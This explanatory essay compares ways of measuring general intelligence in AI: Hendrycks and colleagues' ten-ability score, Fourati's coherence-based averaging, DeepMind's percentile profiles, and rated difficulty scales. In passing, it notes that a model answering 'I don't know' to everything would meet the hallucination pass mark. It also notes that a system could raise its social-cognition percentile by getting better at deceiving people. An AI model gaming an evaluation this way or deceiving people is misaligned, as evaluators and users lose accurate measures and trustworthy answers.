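Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally partly because they don't know which ones matter most in AI systems. They point out that fluid reasoning strongly predicts other test results in people but may not in AI. They link the ARC-AGI puzzles to induction, which is worth four points, and ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, which is worth one. Adaptation is the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when it changes. An evaluator who accepted Astra's 99.9% as full proof of both abilities would therefore give Astra only five points out of 100 for them.

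Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the score of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it is 57% of the way to a typical adult. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile, which nine people in ten would miss, and the maths section extends to multivariable calculus. Without a total for ordinary adults, it's hard to say how far below them GPT-5 was.

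The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can apply the definition to a newer model, because it consists of written task descriptions that people can check by hand. But some tasks leave room for judgement, so two evaluators might give the same model different totals.

### Inhibition and abstention among the hundred points

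Inhibition is not among the ten abilities or their parts, but two classic tests of cognitive control are included under other names. The Stroop task sets the pass mark for "naming facility", the ability to name things quickly, and card sorting sets the one for adaptation. Each is worth one percentage point, so a system that failed both and passed everything else would still score 98%. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for adaptation.

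The Stroop pass mark also suits people better than models. A system passes if its Stroop effect is under 90 milliseconds, which makes sense for people because the conflict between word and ink mainly slows them down. In models, the conflict tends to cause wrong answers instead. Suppose a model sees "red" in blue ink and answers "red", as fast as when word and ink match. Its Stroop effect is zero milliseconds, so it meets the pass mark as worded, although it has failed the task. An evaluator would presumably notice this, but would then need a different pass mark.

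Abstention is better represented, with four points for avoiding hallucinations. One sample question asks for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, which never took place. The pass mark is a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with search turned off. GPT-5 got none of the four points. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would meet the pass mark, though it would lose points for general knowledge.

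A system earns no points for refusing a harmful request or stopping when it lacks permission. The closest item is a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, on which a system must score above 80%. This tests whether the system can recognise that an action is wrong, not whether it would refrain from doing it.

### Ways of combining the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, they write, and they recommend publishing the profile as well as the total. The total misleads here because it is an arithmetic mean, which lets nine strong abilities make up for a missing one. Other ways of averaging are less forgiving:

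- geometric mean = tenth root of (score 1 × score 2 × … × score 10)
- harmonic mean = 10 / (1/score 1 + 1/score 2 + … + 1/score 10)
- minimum = the lowest of the ten scores

Three invented profiles show how much the choice matters:

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
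| All ten at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first system scores 30 points higher than the third on the arithmetic mean but does worse on every other measure. Raising the first system's missing ability to 10% adds one point to its arithmetic mean and 79 points to its geometric mean.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the arithmetic mean for this reason. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest limits what the whole system can do. Instead of choosing one kind of average, Fourati uses a formula that covers them all:

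M(p) = [ average of (score to the power p) ] to the power 1/p

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further it approaches the minimum. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It cuts GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Fourati starts from a total for GPT-5 one point above the 57% in the table.)

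These results depend heavily on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, equivalent to a score of 0.0001%. Applying the same floor to the scores in the table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 15%. A floor of 1% would raise that to 39%, and would raise Fourati's overall measure from 24% to roughly 36%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to tell 0.0001% from 1%, so the choice between them shouldn't change the result so much.

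Fourati offers some outside support for the lower figures. On ARC-AGI-2, the Pro version of GPT-5 scored about 18% and another version scored 10%, both closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard language benchmark. These matches are weak evidence, because percentages from different tests don't share a scale and an easier set of puzzles would have produced a worse match. A test of one ability is also an odd check on a measure of ten.

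A bigger problem is that no formula that treats all ten abilities alike can be right in every case. A deaf mathematician might score 100% on everything except auditory processing, where she scores zero. Her arithmetic mean would be 90% and her geometric mean 0%, the same as for the system with amnesia. Few people would doubt that she has general intelligence, but many would doubt that a system that can't remember what happened yesterday has it. To treat the two cases differently, an evaluator has to decide which abilities are essential, which can't be done by averaging scores.

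The same choice of how to average comes up within each ability. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds with half marks for induction and zero for adaptation. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would reduce the 70% to 19% with the original weights, or to 5% with equal ones. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter measure.

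### DeepMind's percentiles

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier tests of progress towards AGI miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their framework reports each of its ten faculties as a percentile, the share of the human sample that the system outperforms. People must do the same tasks as the system under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks should be private and vary in difficulty and format, and each should target a particular ability. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

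So far this is only a proposal. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with profiles of three hypothetical systems and score no real model. They say existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. The company tried to fill some of these gaps with a Kaggle contest.

A high puzzle score is only a small part of the framework's profile, because fluid reasoning is one of several kinds of problem solving, alongside maths, algorithms, common sense and scientific discovery. The framework gives abstention more attention than most tests do, because metacognition includes knowing one's limitations and judging how likely an answer is to be right. It also lists inhibitory control as one of six executive functions, but the profile could still hide a weakness in it, because the simplest way to score a faculty is to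 average its tasks. A system that scored 95% on the other five functions and 20% on inhibition would average 82.5%. If the median person scored 75%, the system would be above the median in executive functions despite its very poor inhibition.

A percentile shows how a system ranks against people, not how well it does the task. If nearly all adults score between 98% and 100% on a test of recognising everyday objects, a system that scores 96% will rank near the bottom. On a very hard test where the median person scores 5%, a system might reach the 90th percentile with a score of 20%. The raw score is more useful for some purposes, so evaluators should publish both.

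Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. But if people's scores on any two faculties correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. The other ten people have general intelligence too, so a below-median score on some faculty can't by itself show that a system lacks it. A score lower than almost any adult's would be better evidence of a gap.

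A higher percentile isn't always desirable either. The framework counts deception and persuasion as social skills, while noting that both could be harmful, so a system could raise its social cognition score by getting better at deceiving people.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Percentiles also depend on who is in the human sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes a method that avoids this by having raters give each question a level on a set of scales, one for each ability the question might require. A system's results on many rated questions then determine its level on each scale, regardless of which people or models took the same test.

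*Scales++* (2025) uses the method to pick smaller and cheaper sets of test questions. GPT-4o rates questions from 0 to 5 using the method's 18 rubrics. *Scales++* uses 16 of them, including logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning, verbal comprehension, social cognition, five kinds of knowledge, and "calibrating knowns and unknowns".

The AbstentionBench question about a dog's medicine, which leaves out the dog's weight, shows how this could work. A rater might give it 1 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for applied science and 3 for calibrating knowns and unknowns. Suppose a system can usually handle questions up to level 4 on the first two scales but only level 2 on the third. We would expect it to fail this question, probably by making up a weight, even though the arithmetic is easy for it. An average score on a medical benchmark couldn't support this prediction, because it treats all the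 questions alike.

The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. If a "reasoning" test consists mostly of questions rated 4 for knowledge of natural science and 1 for logical reasoning, a high score on it is mainly evidence of crystallized knowledge.

The researchers automate such predictions with an assessor, a separate model that uses the ratings to estimate whether a system will succeed on a given question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports high predictive power even for tasks and benchmarks the assessor has not seen. This matters for certification, which relies on an inference from tested tasks to untested ones. Researchers can check that inference by counting how many of the assessor's predictions come true. However, correct predictions about exam questions are much weaker evidence about whether a system could run a payroll department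 for a month.

The method can predict only the failures that its scales cover, and none of the 16 scales in *Scales++* covers resisting a habitual answer. A rater would probably score the altered bat-and-ball riddle close to 0 on every scale, since it requires only one subtraction. The assessor would then predict success even for a model that answers from memory of the original riddle. Adding a scale for inhibition could fix this, but only if raters can tell which questions trigger a habit in a model. A rater such as GPT-4o might not notice that a question does this, for the same reason that another model gets the question wrong.

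Scales that don't depend on a human sample can't by themselves show whether a system is at human level. Researchers would have to give the rated questions to people as well.

### Whether human categories suit machines

All these proposals use categories that people find meaningful, and two of the proposals come directly from research on human minds. Burnell and colleagues admit that some human abilities may not matter in AI, and that AI systems will develop abilities missing from their list. Some systems already have such abilities, for example sensing distance with lasers.

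The human groupings may not work well for models either, since they barely helped Hou and colleagues predict models' scores on psychological tasks. If that holds more widely, a single score for "executive functions" may describe a person much better than it describes a model. An evaluator could still report scores on the individual tasks, but the profile would be much longer.

A profile also needs a valid test for every part. If each of ten tests independently had a 90% chance of measuring the right ability, the chance that all ten did would be 35%. The Stroop pass mark shows how a test that works for people can fail with a model. But one flawed test harms a profile less than it harms a single total, because readers can ignore that test's row.

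It is harder to decide what counts as part of an AI than what counts as part of a person. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off search and other external tools when they test memory. They call using a strength to cover for a weakness a "capability contortion". For example, a system that can't store memories might reread a very long conversation instead. Their concern is sensible because such workarounds are expensive and may fail on work that takes weeks.

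But this rule is hard to apply consistently. A model that reasons in writing before it answers also uses one ability to support another, and Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can include such reasoning. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights could count as long-term memory, but they regard a searchable database as a poor substitute. Even if a system with a good enough database could do everything an educated adult can, it would lose points under their rules. A total below 100% therefore doesn't prove that a system falls short of their own informal definition of AGI.

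Burnell and colleagues instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They accept that a model's apparent intelligence will then depend on its harness, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. Testing the whole system is the better way to predict what a customer will get, but turning tools off is better for finding out which part of the system is responsible for the results.

Even a sound profile is likely to end up as one number. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile, but their abstract gives the totals of 27% and 57% without the ten scores behind them. Fourati objects to those totals but replaces them with two other totals. Burnell and colleagues give no total, but a rule such as "above the median on all ten" turns their profile into a pass or fail.

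Any total also depends on whose needs set the weights. Someone who wants only knowledge, reading and writing, maths and reasoning could score GPT-5 at 36 out of 40, or 90%. Someone who wants an assistant that remembers clients and recalls facts accurately might count only the two kinds of long-term memory and score GPT-5 at 4 out of 20, or 20%. Both totals are correct, and each is more useful to the person who chose it than the overall 57%. Burnell and colleagues would still advise both people to test the system on the actual job before using it.
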